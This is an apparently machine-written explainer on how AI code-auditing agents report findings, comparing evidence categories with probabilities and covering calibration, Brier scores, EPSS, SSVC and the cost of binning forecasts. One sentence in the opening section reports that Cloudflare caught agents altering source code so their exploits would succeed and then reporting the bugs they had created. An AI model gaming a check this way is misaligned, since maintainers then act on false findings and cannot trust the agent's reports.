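# Evidence Categories or Probabilities: How AI Agents Should Report Their Findings

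## Two ways an agent can report a finding

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, choosing which files to open, which commands to run and when to stop. Companies use agents to audit source code for security flaws, find what triggered an alert and check factual claims. The agent then reports its findings, each of which is a single claim that can turn out true or false, such as "this function has an exploitable flaw". The person reading the report usually did not watch the investigation and needs to know how much to rely on each finding.

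An agent can report a finding as a verdict, which is a label from a short fixed list ("confirmed", "not reproduced"), as a probability ("82% likely to be real"), or as both. The choice affects what the reader can check and whether anyone can later judge how well the agent performed.

The choice is urgent in code auditing because agents now produce findings in bulk, and many of them are right. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, reports that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of one AI system's 1,752 assessed findings. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from the network company Cloudflare, describes a triage system that holds 13,841 findings from 145 code repositories. Hardly any team could reread the code behind all of those findings, so readers depend heavily on the few words at the top of each.

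### One finding, written twice

Suppose an agent audits a web application that lets users upload zip archives. It reads the function that unpacks them and notices that the program uses each file name in the archive, unchanged, to decide where to write the file. A malicious name could therefore place a file elsewhere on the server, perhaps on top of a configuration file. The agent could send the maintainer, the person responsible for the code, this:

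> This finding has been traced but not reproduced. The file name passes unchecked from the uploaded archive to the write call, but the agent has not run an exploit.

Or it could send this:

> 82% likely to be a real flaw.

The maintainer learns from the evidence category where to look and what work remains, which is to build a malicious archive and upload it. If the agent overlooked a check, the maintainer can dispute the claim by pointing to the line, and close the finding in minutes. But the category does not show how often findings like this are correct. The verdict would be the same in an application where nearly all of them might be wrong, because its framework cleans file names before they reach this function, as in one where nearly all might be right.

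A reliable probability fills that gap, because a maintainer with forty findings and one free afternoon can sort by it. But a figure like "82%" gives the maintainer no evidence to inspect and doesn't show whether another hour of testing would settle the matter.

If the agent then builds the archive, uploads it, and sees the file land in the wrong directory, the verdict becomes "confirmed: reproduced by a test" and the probability rises, perhaps to 98%. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include SAST* describes this step as separating "this could be a problem" from "this is a problem". The auditing agent in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) runs a proof of concept, a small working demonstration of the attack, when it can. When it can't, it reports the unresolved conditions and keeps its conclusion conservative.

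Even a successful test does not raise the probability to 100%, because the test may be flawed. Cloudflare caught agents editing the source code so that their exploits would work, then reporting the bugs they had created.

Many findings come with neither an evidence category nor a probability, only a vague hedge that readers can't check or sort by. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) criticizes models for hedging with "possibly" and "could in theory", and reports that their hedged findings vastly outnumber the solid ones.

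### Labels for evidence and labels for ranges

An agent can report a finding with either an evidence category or a binned probability. An evidence category is defined by an observation or a check, such as a test reproducing the flaw or the vendor acknowledging it. A binned probability is a label for a range of probabilities, such as "likely" for 55 to 80%. Both appear in a finished report as a word in a coloured box, so people easily confuse them.

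CERT/CC's *Report Confidence* describes evidence categories from CVSS, a standard scheme for rating software flaws. A flaw is "Confirmed" when, for example, someone can reproduce it or the vendor has acknowledged it. It is "Reasonable" when researchers have published significant details but are not sure of the root cause, or lack the source code to check. "Unknown" covers reports of harm whose cause nobody has established. The categories do not include percentages.

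The scanner in *Agent Audit* (2026) instead computes a score for each finding and uses it to assign one of four labels: BLOCK (0.92 and up), WARN (0.60 and up), INFO (0.30 and up) or SUPPRESSED. BLOCK means only that the score was at least 0.92, not that the scanner made any particular check. CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, labels the precision of its queries, or search rules, from "low" to "very-high". According to *Metadata for CodeQL queries*, these labels indicate what percentage of a query's results are true positives. They express probability, but for a query's results as a whole rather than for any one alert.

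Readers can tell an evidence category from a binned probability by asking what new information would change the label. If the maintainer learns that the last thirty findings of this type in this codebase were false alarms, a binned probability should drop, but "traced, not reproduced" should stay the same because the agent still traced the path and did not reproduce the flaw. If a colleague then runs the exploit and it works, the evidence category has to change, while a finding already in the top bin stays there.

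Some scales mix evidence categories and probabilities. *Security review*, a copy of the instructions for an Anthropic code-review command, has the model score a finding 0.9 to 1.0 when it has identified a definite exploit path, "tested if possible". A clear pattern with known methods of exploitation scores 0.8 to 0.9, a suspicious pattern that needs specific conditions scores 0.7 to 0.8, and the model leaves out anything lower. Each range is defined by a kind of evidence, so nothing in the definitions ensures that nine in ten findings scored 0.9 are real.

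Labels that bin a score lose detail, and this is often used as an argument against labels in general. In *Agent Audit*'s scheme, findings at 0.61 and 0.91 both come out as WARN, so the reader can't see the difference between the scanner's scores. The label "traced, not reproduced" doesn't have this problem because it describes what the agent did rather than rounding off a number. Two findings might both deserve 82% even though the agent has only traced one and has reproduced the other in a test set-up that may not match the live server. The maintainer's next step differs between them, and the number alone would hide that.

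Findings in the same evidence category can differ widely in probability, and a report that gives only the category doesn't show the difference. A critic who raises this weakness has to argue for it separately and show that the agent had a probability worth reporting.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

Reports also use the word "confidence" for at least three things: the probability that the finding is true, the quality of the evidence behind that probability, and a raw model score that may not behave like a probability.

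An agent might put 50% on the claim that the upload flaw affects a particular server because it has only glanced at a function name and has no idea. Or it might have read everything and worked out that the flaw appears only with a certain setting switched on, which half of all administrators do. Another hour of reading the code would probably change the first estimate a lot and the second hardly at all. US intelligence estimates separate the probability of a claim from the quality of the information behind it. Analysts pair a likelihood word with a confidence level, and "high confidence" generally means good information, not a high probability. Tessl's *Security Validation*, a copy of instructions for OpenAI's Codex Security, uses confidence in a sense closer to this one. The agent bases its confidence level on the validation method and the evidence, and also reports the remaining uncertainty.

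*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists several kinds of raw score: the probability a model assigns to the text it produces, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. The paper warns against substituting one for another, because a model's internal probabilities can match outcomes well while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse.

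Votes are another kind of evidence. According to gmagazine, three verifier agents in Anthropic's Claude Security plugin examine each finding, and it stays in the report if at least two vote for it. A finding can be rated "high" confidence if the vote is unanimous, but no higher than "medium" if it is split. Agreement is useful information, but verifiers that run on the same model can share a blind spot.

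A raw score can still be useful as a filter. nikiforovall.blog's *Claude Code Security* (2026), an engineer's teardown of two Anthropic tools, describes a command in which a second agent scores each candidate and the program drops everything below 8. This works if better findings get higher scores, even if findings scored 8 aren't right 80% of the time. The engineer admits that the program drops a finding scored 7 even when the judging agent called it "likely a real issue."

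A confidence score can be misread when nobody has defined what it means. The report form in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) has a true-or-false verdict, a reason with evidence, and a "confidence" from 0 to 1. An agent that enters "false" and 0.9 is presumably 90% sure the finding is wrong, but a program that sorts by confidence alone would put that finding near the top of the queue.

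### Ten findings and three agents

Once people know which findings were true, they can check whether an agent's numbers should be called probabilities. In the invented example below, three agents each assessed the same ten findings.

| Finding | Real? | Flat agent | Sorting agent | Inflating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | yes | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | yes | 50% | 80% | 90% |
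| 4 | yes | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | no | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 6 | yes | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 7 | no | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 8 | no | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 9 | no | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 10 | no | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| **Brier score** | | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The base rate is the share of all candidate findings that are true, before anyone examines them. Here it is five in ten, or 50%.

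Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. The sorting agent put 80% on five findings, of which four were real, and 20% on five, of which one was real, so it is perfectly calibrated. The inflating agent is not: only one in five of its 70% findings was real. (Ten findings are far too few to establish any of this in practice. A calibrated agent could easily see three or five real findings out of five at 80%, by luck.)

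The flat agent is also perfectly calibrated, since it put 50% on every finding and half were real, but its probabilities are useless for deciding what to read first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point with a model that always states 70% and is right 70% of the time. If the system with the 90.6% confirmation rate had put "91%" on all 1,752 of its findings, its calibration would have been close to perfect, but nobody would have known which 165 or so were unconfirmed.

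The flat agent lacks discrimination, the ability to give true findings higher probabilities than false ones. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a random true finding scores above a random false one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the inflating agent does as well as the sorting agent.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a real finding and 0 for a false one:

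$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A finding reported at 80% gets a penalty of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is real and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is not. The sorting agent gets eight penalties of 0.04 and two of 0.64, which average 0.16. The inflating agent scores worse than the flat one, even though it orders its findings better, because the score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

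The inflating agent is still more useful than the flat agent. With a long enough record of outcomes, someone could relabel its 90s as 80 and its 70s as 20, and its reports would then match the sorting agent's. Relabelling can't help the flat agent, because its reports don't distinguish between findings. Designers also cannot count on model developers to have checked calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through public technical reports and model cards from nine model families and found no calibration results in any of them.

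### The probability of what?

These measures are useful only once someone has defined what counts as "true". Even "82% likely to be real" is too vague. Cloudflare describes the hard part of triage as deciding which bugs are real, which are exploitable and which need fixing now, and those questions can have different answers for the same flaw. For example, it may be certain that the upload function lacks a check, but an attacker's ability to use that depends on who is allowed to upload archives. If only administrators can, perhaps nobody outside can reach the flaw. The likelihood that someone will exploit it this month depends on the attackers.

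For a single server, a flaw must exist to be exploitable and must be exploitable to be exploited this month, so the probabilities of these events cannot rise in that order. An agent that puts 60% on "the flaw is real" and 70% on "it can be exploited" has made a mistake that a few lines of code could catch. The events also require different evidence. Cloudflare uses a separate agent to trace whether an attacker's input reaches a bug from outside the system. Anthropic's *Claude Security* documentation describes a command that produces a file marking each finding's preconditions as met, not met or not shown, which is an evidence category for exploitability.

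The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public model that scores known software flaws, is a good example of how to specify an event and a deadline. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* define the score as the probability of observing any exploitation attempts against a vulnerability in the next 30 days. The score covers attempts anywhere in the world, so it is not the probability of a successful attack on one's own server. Where there is direct evidence of exploitation, that evidence should supersede the score.

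Severity is also separate from the likelihood of an attack. CMS's *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, a US government guide, repeats the warning in the CVSS documentation that a severity score alone does not measure risk. Fluid Attacks' *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* gives the example of a flaw in the software package vm2 that had the maximum severity of 10.0 but an EPSS score of 1.04% on November 3, 2026. The severity score rates how bad an attack would be, while the EPSS score estimates how likely anyone is to try it. A report can include severity without likelihood. The fields that Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* lists for its hosted auditing product include severity, evidence, how the attack works and why Claude believes the finding, but no probability.

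In its second message to the maintainer, the agent should have written something like, "There is an 82% chance that an ordinary user of the current version can write a file outside the upload directory by uploading a crafted archive." This is longer, but two people could later agree on whether the claim was true.

### What a designer has to settle

The remaining choices depend on one another, and a designer can take them in roughly this order:

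1. Which decisions does the report serve, and above what probability does acting on a finding cost less on average than ignoring it?
2. How much does a reader lose when a number shrinks to one of a few labels?
3. Do this agent's probabilities carry any information? Agents often overstate them, so the designer has to test.
4. What evidence earns each verdict?
5. Medical laboratories also choose between categories and probabilities when they report tests. Which of their practices carry over?
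6. If the report uses words such as "likely", do readers take them to mean the same thing?
7. What do readers do differently on seeing a number, a word or a label?
8. Does the answer change for an operator, who must act on alarms as they arrive, often in the middle of other work?
9. How can someone score the agent so that overstatement does not pay?
10. If a report carries both a verdict and a probability, how should they fit together on the page?
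11. For which jobs is one of them enough?

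## Working out which decisions the report must serve

Before choosing between verdicts and probabilities, a designer needs to know who will read the report and what they can do about a finding. Suppose a finding is reported as "82% likely to be a real flaw." Whether it justifies an afternoon of testing depends on how easily the reader can spare the time and what happens if the flaw is real and nobody looks, both of which vary between readers.

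### The action threshold

Suppose that acting on a finding costs C, whether or not the finding is real, and prevents a loss L if it is. Let p be the probability that it is real. A reader who acts pays C. A reader who ignores the finding loses L with probability p, which comes to pL on average. Acting is cheaper when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. If a check takes one hour and a missed flaw leads to ten hours of repairs, the threshold is 10%. L includes only the loss that acting would prevent, so if the check prevents only half of those repairs, the threshold doubles to 20%.

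This reader needs to know only whether a finding's probability is above or below 10%. A verdict with two values, split at exactly 10%, leads to the same choices as the full probability. The same holds with more options. Someone who can ignore a finding, spend an hour on it or take the server offline has at most two thresholds, so three labels split at those thresholds are enough.

If a reader's threshold is t, a misplaced cut adds an avoidable loss of |p − t| × L for each finding it puts on the wrong side of t. This loss is negligible when p is just past t and large when p is far from it. Readers have different thresholds, so a cut that suits one will usually cause losses for another. Even one maintainer can have several thresholds, because rereading a function takes much less effort than making an emergency release.

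### Two hundred candidate flaws

In this invented example, an agent has examined 200 candidate flaws, of which 40 are real. It reports them under three verdicts. A verdict's hit rate is the share of its findings that later prove true.

| Verdict | Findings | Real | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Indicated | 70 | 11 | 16% |
| Not reproduced | 100 | 2 | 2% |

Two people read the report, and both lose 10 hours for every real flaw they ignore. Reader A can check a finding in 1 hour, so checking is worthwhile for A when the finding is more than 10% likely to be a real flaw. Reader B needs 6 hours per check, so B's threshold is 60%.

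Both A and B should check the confirmed findings and skip those that the agent did not reproduce. A should also check all 70 "indicated" findings, because checking them would take 70 hours and ignoring them would lose 110. B should ignore them and lose the 110 hours, because checking them would take 420.

Now suppose the agent also gives probabilities that split the "indicated" class into 20 findings at 40%, of which 8 are real, and 50 findings at 6%, of which 3 are real. A checks the 20 and ignores the 50, which brings A's total to 20 + 30 = 50 hours instead of 70. B gains nothing, since 40% and 6% are both below 60%.

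The next table gives the total hours each reader loses under several kinds of report. With no report, A would check all 200 candidates, because the base rate of 20% is above A's threshold, and B would check none.

| Report | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 400 |
| Two verdicts, cut at 10% | 100 | 350 |
| Two verdicts, cut at 60% | 160 | 310 |
| Three verdicts | 120 | 310 |
| Three verdicts plus probabilities | 100 | 310 |

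Most of the benefit comes from the verdicts, which save A 80 hours and B 90. The probabilities save A another 20. Splitting the findings into two classes at A's threshold helps A as much as the probabilities do, but B loses 40 hours because the split puts the twenty findings at 40% in the same class as the confirmed ones. If the split is at B's threshold instead, A loses 60 hours.

### When more detail cannot hurt

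In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that a reader who uses a report correctly never does worse with a finer version of it, however bad each kind of mistake would be for that reader. This is because the reader can ignore the extra detail and make the same choices as before. Blackwell also proved the converse. If every possible reader does at least as well with one report as with another, someone could produce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding noise.

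One report is finer than another if a reader can work out the second from the first, regardless of how many labels each has. In the table above, A does better with two verdicts cut at 10% than with three verdicts. But a reader can't work out the two-way verdict from the three-way one, because "indicated" findings fall on both sides of 10%. Neither report is finer than the other, so Blackwell's result does not rank them, and each suits some readers better.

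Blackwell's result assumes that the reader uses the report correctly, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the agent's probabilities were worthless, and it assigned 40% to 20 "indicated" findings picked at random. Those 20 would contain about three real flaws, and the other 50 about eight. If A trusted the numbers, the class would take about 99 hours, compared with 70 if A had only the verdict. A reader who knew the numbers were worthless would ignore them and lose nothing. Blackwell's result also leaves out the time it takes to read and understand the extra detail.

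### Readers with a fixed budget

Some readers cannot act on everything above their threshold, so they need the findings ranked. A team with time for 40 checks would take the 30 confirmed findings and then ten of the 70 "indicated" ones. The verdict alone doesn't rank those 70, so the team would have to choose ten arbitrarily and could expect one or two real flaws among them. If the report gave probabilities, the team could choose all ten from the 40% group and expect four.

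Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, measured this problem on published flaws. They ranked 38,368 flaws from 2025 by CVSS severity and again by EPSS probability, using the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication, then selected the top 5% of each ranking, or 1,919 flaws. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, so they can take at most 101 values. The CVSS cut-off fell within a group of 3,743 flaws that all scored 9.8, so a tie-breaking rule, earliest publication first, filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. EPSS scores are much finer, and only seven flaws were tied at the EPSS cut-off.

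The study then counted how many of the selected flaws entered the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, over the following 180 days. Of the 40 flaws that entered it, the EPSS list had included 16 and the CVSS list 5. The CVSS list could have included at most 9, however ties were broken. For the first quarter of 2026, though, CVSS included 4 of 11 and EPSS 3, and which list did better depended on the tie-breaking rule. Eleven cases are too few to show much. The 2025 result also doesn't isolate the effect of a finer scale, because EPSS estimates the likelihood of exploitation while CVSS rates severity.

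### Findings that someone will combine

Readers often need an answer that depends on several findings at once. Suppose an attack works only if five separate flaws are all real, and the agent gives each a probability of 90%. If the findings are independent, the probability that all five are real is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

If an agent called each step "very likely", the reader could not tell that the whole attack is only slightly more likely than not to work. Binned probabilities allow only a rough calculation. If "likely" means 55 to 80%, the chance that five independent "likely" findings are all true is between 5% and 33%. Evidence categories alone allow no calculation, but a team that has measured how often its "confirmed" findings are true can use that rate as the probability.

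If five findings at 90% all rest on the same assumption about the framework, and so are either all correct or all wrong, the chance that all five are correct is 90%. If their errors never overlap, that chance is 50%. An agent that expects someone to combine its findings should therefore state which of them share an assumption.

The opposite question is whether at least one of many flaws will be exploited. Romanosky and Jacobs, in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, explain how to answer it with EPSS scores for a laptop, a network or a whole office. For independent flaws, the probability of at least one exploitation is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A hundred flaws at 1% each give 63%, even though each would be labeled "low".

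The same arithmetic works across time. In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, Mell and Spring (2025) use a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation. In one example, a WordPress plugin flaw never scored above 16% in any of 20 consecutive periods, but the 20 scores together give a probability of 70%. Mell and Spring warn that the method could amplify small errors if it wrongly assumes independence, and that nobody has yet measured its accuracy.

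Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, extend the 30-day score to a full year with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30). They assume the score stays constant, which they call a naive assumption. This formula turns the 1.04% score of the vm2 flaw mentioned earlier into about 12% over a year.

### The dispute between EPSS and SSVC

Vulnerability management faces the same choice between categories and probabilities. EPSS estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a scheme from Carnegie Mellon University, uses categories and no overall score. An SSVC user answers a few questions about a flaw, each with a short list of permitted answers, and looks up the resulting action in a decision table. In one version the actions are "defer", "scheduled", "out-of-cycle" and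 "immediate".

One question concerns exploitation, and its answers are evidence categories. "None" means there is no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept. "Public PoC" means a typical proof of concept is public or the method of exploitation is well known. "Active" requires shared, observable and reliable evidence that real attackers are using the exploit.

Romanosky and Jacobs, who write for the EPSS project, explain why the project does not label its scores "high", "medium" or "low". Any cut-off is subjective, so users will disagree about where it should go. A cut-off at 0.5 also separates flaws scored 0.499 and 0.501 as sharply as flaws scored 0.001 and 0.999. Romanosky and Jacobs concede that people find probabilities hard to interpret, especially when most scores are below 10%, and they recommend adding a percentile. In 2022, a score of 10% was higher than the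 scores of about 88% of flaws.

SSVC's maintainers agree in CERT/CC's *Combining EPSS with other Exploitation-Related Decision Points* that a data provider should avoid losing information early. But they reply that a person choosing among a few options must reduce the number to one of them anyway, and that bins make this easier. They offer several ready-made scales, from a single cut at 50% to seven likelihood words, and invite users to make their own.

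The point about 0.499 and 0.501 is weak when the cut sits at the reader's own action threshold, because acting on a finding that close to the threshold is about as good as not acting. The point about users disagreeing is much stronger, because EPSS publishes one file for everybody and no set of bins could match all its users' thresholds. An organization that knows its own threshold can bin the scores for itself with little harm, just as some medical reports attach a recommended action to each category. So it makes sense for EPSS to publish numbers and for SSVC users to bin them. An auditing agent is more like an SSVC user if it reports to one team with a known threshold, and more like EPSS if its findings go to many teams.

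### A table that merges the two

CERT/CC's guide also works through an example in which an organization combines three inputs into one SSVC exploitation value. The inputs are the EPSS score in five bands, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, and the "exploit maturity" field from CVSS, which records whether anyone has reported an attack or published a proof of concept. Every flaw in the KEV catalog becomes "active". For the rest, the sample table gives these results:

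| Exploit maturity | EPSS below 30% | 30–55% | 55–75% | 75–90% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported | none | none | none | public PoC | active |
| Proof of concept | public PoC | public PoC | active | active | active |
| Attacked | active | active | active | active | active |

In the top row, a flaw with no known proof of concept and no reported attack becomes "public PoC" at 80% and "active" at 95%. CERT/CC's *Related Vulnerability Management Systems* defends this on the grounds that EPSS predicts whether a flaw will move from "none" to "active", so a high enough score could count as a further reason to treat it as active. That may well be a sensible rule for deciding what to patch, but someone who sees "active" will expect evidence of attacks, and for this flaw there isn't any. The label now mixes an evidence category with a binned probability, and the reader cannot tell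 which one produced it. The organization could avoid this by leaving the evidence value unchanged and putting the table's result in a separate field, such as "treat as active".

Mell and Spring combine the inputs the other way round. Their composite is the largest of three numbers: the current EPSS score, their own estimate of past exploitation, and a value of 1 if the flaw is in a KEV list. A KEV listing therefore overrides the forecast, which is never treated as evidence of exploitation. They chose this method because the EPSS model does not take past exploitation as an input, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. The composite covers past exploitation as well as the next 30 days, while EPSS covers only the next 30 days.

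In a second example, CERT/CC's *EPSS Quantile Binning as an SSVC Amplifier*, the EPSS percentile moves the final action up or down. A flaw in the top quarter of all scores rises two levels, so "scheduled" becomes "immediate". On the 2022 figures, that quarter includes many flaws with less than a 10% chance of exploitation. CERT/CC warns readers not to take these rules as advice and calls them rather aggressive. The same guide suggests a simpler combination, in which teams use the raw EPSS score to sort the flaws within one action category.

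### What an EPSS score measures

A number is useful for a decision only if it is the probability of something the reader cares about. Jonathan Spring, who later co-wrote the NIST paper, questioned whether EPSS meets this condition in a post for CERT/CC (2022). He accepted that EPSS produces probabilities but called the phrase "exploited in the wild" misleading. As far as he knew, a flaw counted as exploited when an intrusion sensor raised an alert for an attempt to attack it over a network, and the sensors belonged to customers of two security vendors. Only about 10% of flaws with a CVE ID, the standard public identifier, had a detection rule, so the sensors could not have reported attacks on the rest.

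Spring guessed that the monitored networks were mostly those of mid-sized, English-speaking businesses in North America. He noted that flaws in internet-connected devices often got low EPSS scores even when attackers were known to be exploiting them. He advised first checking how well EPSS matched one's own environment, and favoured using a high score to set the SSVC value if the match was good.

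The post concerned version 2, and the model has changed a lot since. CERT/CC's later page lists four data sources. Empirical Security, which trains the model, announced version 5 for June 15, 2026 in *EPSS V5 Is Here*. Version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking, up from 0.514 for version 4. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The company also reports better calibration but gives no figure. Better modelling does not remove Spring's concern about whose networks the sensors watch. *FORGE* (2026) also objects that the model uses the existence of exploit code as a major input without anyone checking that the code works. An agent that runs the exploit can supply that evidence.

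Most of an agent's findings will have no EPSS score, because EPSS covers only flaws with a CVE ID. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings through its Project Glasswing, and only 126 had led to published CVEs. The article also reports that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 published flaws found with AI's help. A reader who wants to act only on flaws that attackers will exploit would therefore start from a very low base rate, even if nearly all of the findings are real.

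An agent could fill in the SSVC answers instead, but those answers would need checking too. *FORGE* cites an evaluation in which language models consistently overestimated SSVC values and agreed poorly with experts.

### How far the scoring systems disagree

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. The researchers also sorted the scores into bins and computed Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa between different systems never exceeded 0.03.

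Some of that disagreement comes from the method. The researchers used four bins for comparisons with SSVC and ten equal bins for the rest. Most EPSS scores are below 10%, so in the ten-bin comparisons nearly all of them fall in the lowest bin, however they rank against each other. The researchers also collected every EPSS score on one day in July, when 142 of the flaws did not have one yet. The systems are also designed to answer different questions, as the researchers stress.

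Koscinski and colleagues then looked at the 1,226 flaws in the KEV catalog. In monthly snapshots, only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 50% before they entered the catalog, and 22.4% had no score. The researchers conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor. The missing scores are a gap in coverage, but the low scores do not show that the probabilities are wrong. If 100,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 1,000 of them, and each of those will have had a low but accurate score. Mell and Spring make the same point about their own estimates. The result does show that acting only on scores of at least 50% would miss most exploited flaws. That threshold suits only a reader for whom the burden of acting is half the loss it prevents. The sample table's rule for scores above 90% would have flagged even fewer flaws, since only 8.3% ever reached that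 level in the snapshots.

The SSVC results depended heavily on the reader's stakes. Thirteen of the 600 Microsoft flaws were in the KEV catalog. When Koscinski and colleagues assumed a high impact on the organization's mission and on public well-being, all 13 landed in the most urgent category. When they assumed a low impact, none did, and five landed in the least urgent category. A smaller possible loss raises the action threshold, so an organization with little at stake can reasonably wait. Koscinski and colleagues instead treat the difference as a weakness, because all 13 flaws were under attack.

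Hellsten and colleagues also found strong disagreement when they applied four scoring systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network attacked in 2015. They suggest a composite score. Koscinski and colleagues advise against simply averaging systems that measure different things, and the threshold formula supports their advice. A reader can multiply a probability by a loss in hours and compare the expected loss with the hours that acting would take, but can't work out a threshold for the average of a probability and a severity score of 9.8, because that average has no unit.

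## What forecasts lose when they are grouped into categories

A designer who knows the probability at which the reader would act can set a category boundary there without losing anything the reader needs for that decision. Often nobody knows that threshold, or different readers have different ones. The Brier score then gives a general measure of how much information is lost by using a coarse label.

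### The cost of rounding one forecast

Suppose a calibrated agent puts the probability of a finding at p, but the report shows a label that stands for q. The finding is real with probability p, for a penalty of (1 − q)², and false with probability 1 − p, for a penalty of q². The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term is the score the agent would expect if it reported p itself, so rounding adds (p − q)². On a scale with three equal levels, "high" runs from 66.7% to 100% and its midpoint is 83.3%. Here is what happens to forecasts of 70% and 95% when both come out as "high":

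| Agent's probability | Expected score if reported exactly | Added by rounding to 83.3% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.018 | 8% |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.014 | 29% |

The two losses are about the same size, but the second is a much larger percentage because a 95% forecast has a low expected score to begin with.

The same quantity can be converted into hours. A reader who sees q instead of p chooses wrongly only if the threshold t lies between them, and then loses |p − t| × L, as with any misplaced cut. If t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the average loss is (p − q)² × L/2. With a preventable loss L of ten hours, reporting 70% as 83.3% loses an average of about five minutes per finding. The loss for a particular reader depends on their threshold, ranging from nothing at 50% to about 80 minutes just below 83.3%.

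Using more bins reduces the loss, but the gains shrink quickly. If an agent's forecasts are spread evenly over the scale and each is replaced with the midpoint of its bin, the average loss with B equal bins is 1/(12B²). That is 0.021 for two bins, 0.009 for three and 0.002 for seven, so going from seven bins to exact percentages can recover only 0.002.

*Calibeating* (2022), a paper on improving forecasts after the fact, shows that a bin's Brier score is lowest when its label equals the share of its events that came true. That share can differ from the bin's midpoint. Suppose a "high" bin with a midpoint of 83.3% holds nine findings at 95% for every one at 70%. Reading the label as the midpoint adds 0.014 to the average Brier score, while reading it as 92.5%, the expected hit rate, adds only 0.006. A team can give readers this better value by publishing the hit rate of each verdict.

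All this assumes that p is right. If an agent puts 95% on findings that turn out to be real only 80% of the time, showing 83.3% instead improves its score. Coarse labels can therefore help an overconfident agent, so their effect in practice depends on who is forecasting.

### What happened to 888,328 forecasts

The largest test used data from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The forecasters were volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams and gave a random subset about an hour of training in probabilistic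 reasoning. Each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters".

The forecasters had all given numerical probabilities. The researchers rounded each one to the midpoint of its bin and calculated the percentage by which this worsened a group's Brier score on each question. They compared questions rather than single forecasts because forecasts on the same question are not independent.

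They tried four scales. The first was the official US list of seven likelihood terms, whose ranges differ in width. The second had seven equal bins. The third had three equal bins, to represent "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. The fourth had two bins, to represent phrases such as "we assess", which imply little more than that a claim is probably true. The table gives the mean increase in the Brier score, with the median in brackets.

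| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Trained groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official terms | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

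The superforecasters' mean losses are so large partly because of a few questions on which they were nearly certain and right. A 1% forecast for an event that doesn't happen gets a penalty of 0.0001. Grouping forecasts into three bins changes that 1% to 16.7% and raises the penalty to 0.028, which is 278 times as large. The median loss describes a typical question better, and with three bins it is still a severe 55%.

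Skilled forecasters lose more when their forecasts are grouped into categories. Using three levels made untrained individuals' forecasts about 6% less accurate on average, which a designer might accept for the sake of a simpler report. The same three levels removed much of the accuracy that made the superforecasters worth consulting.

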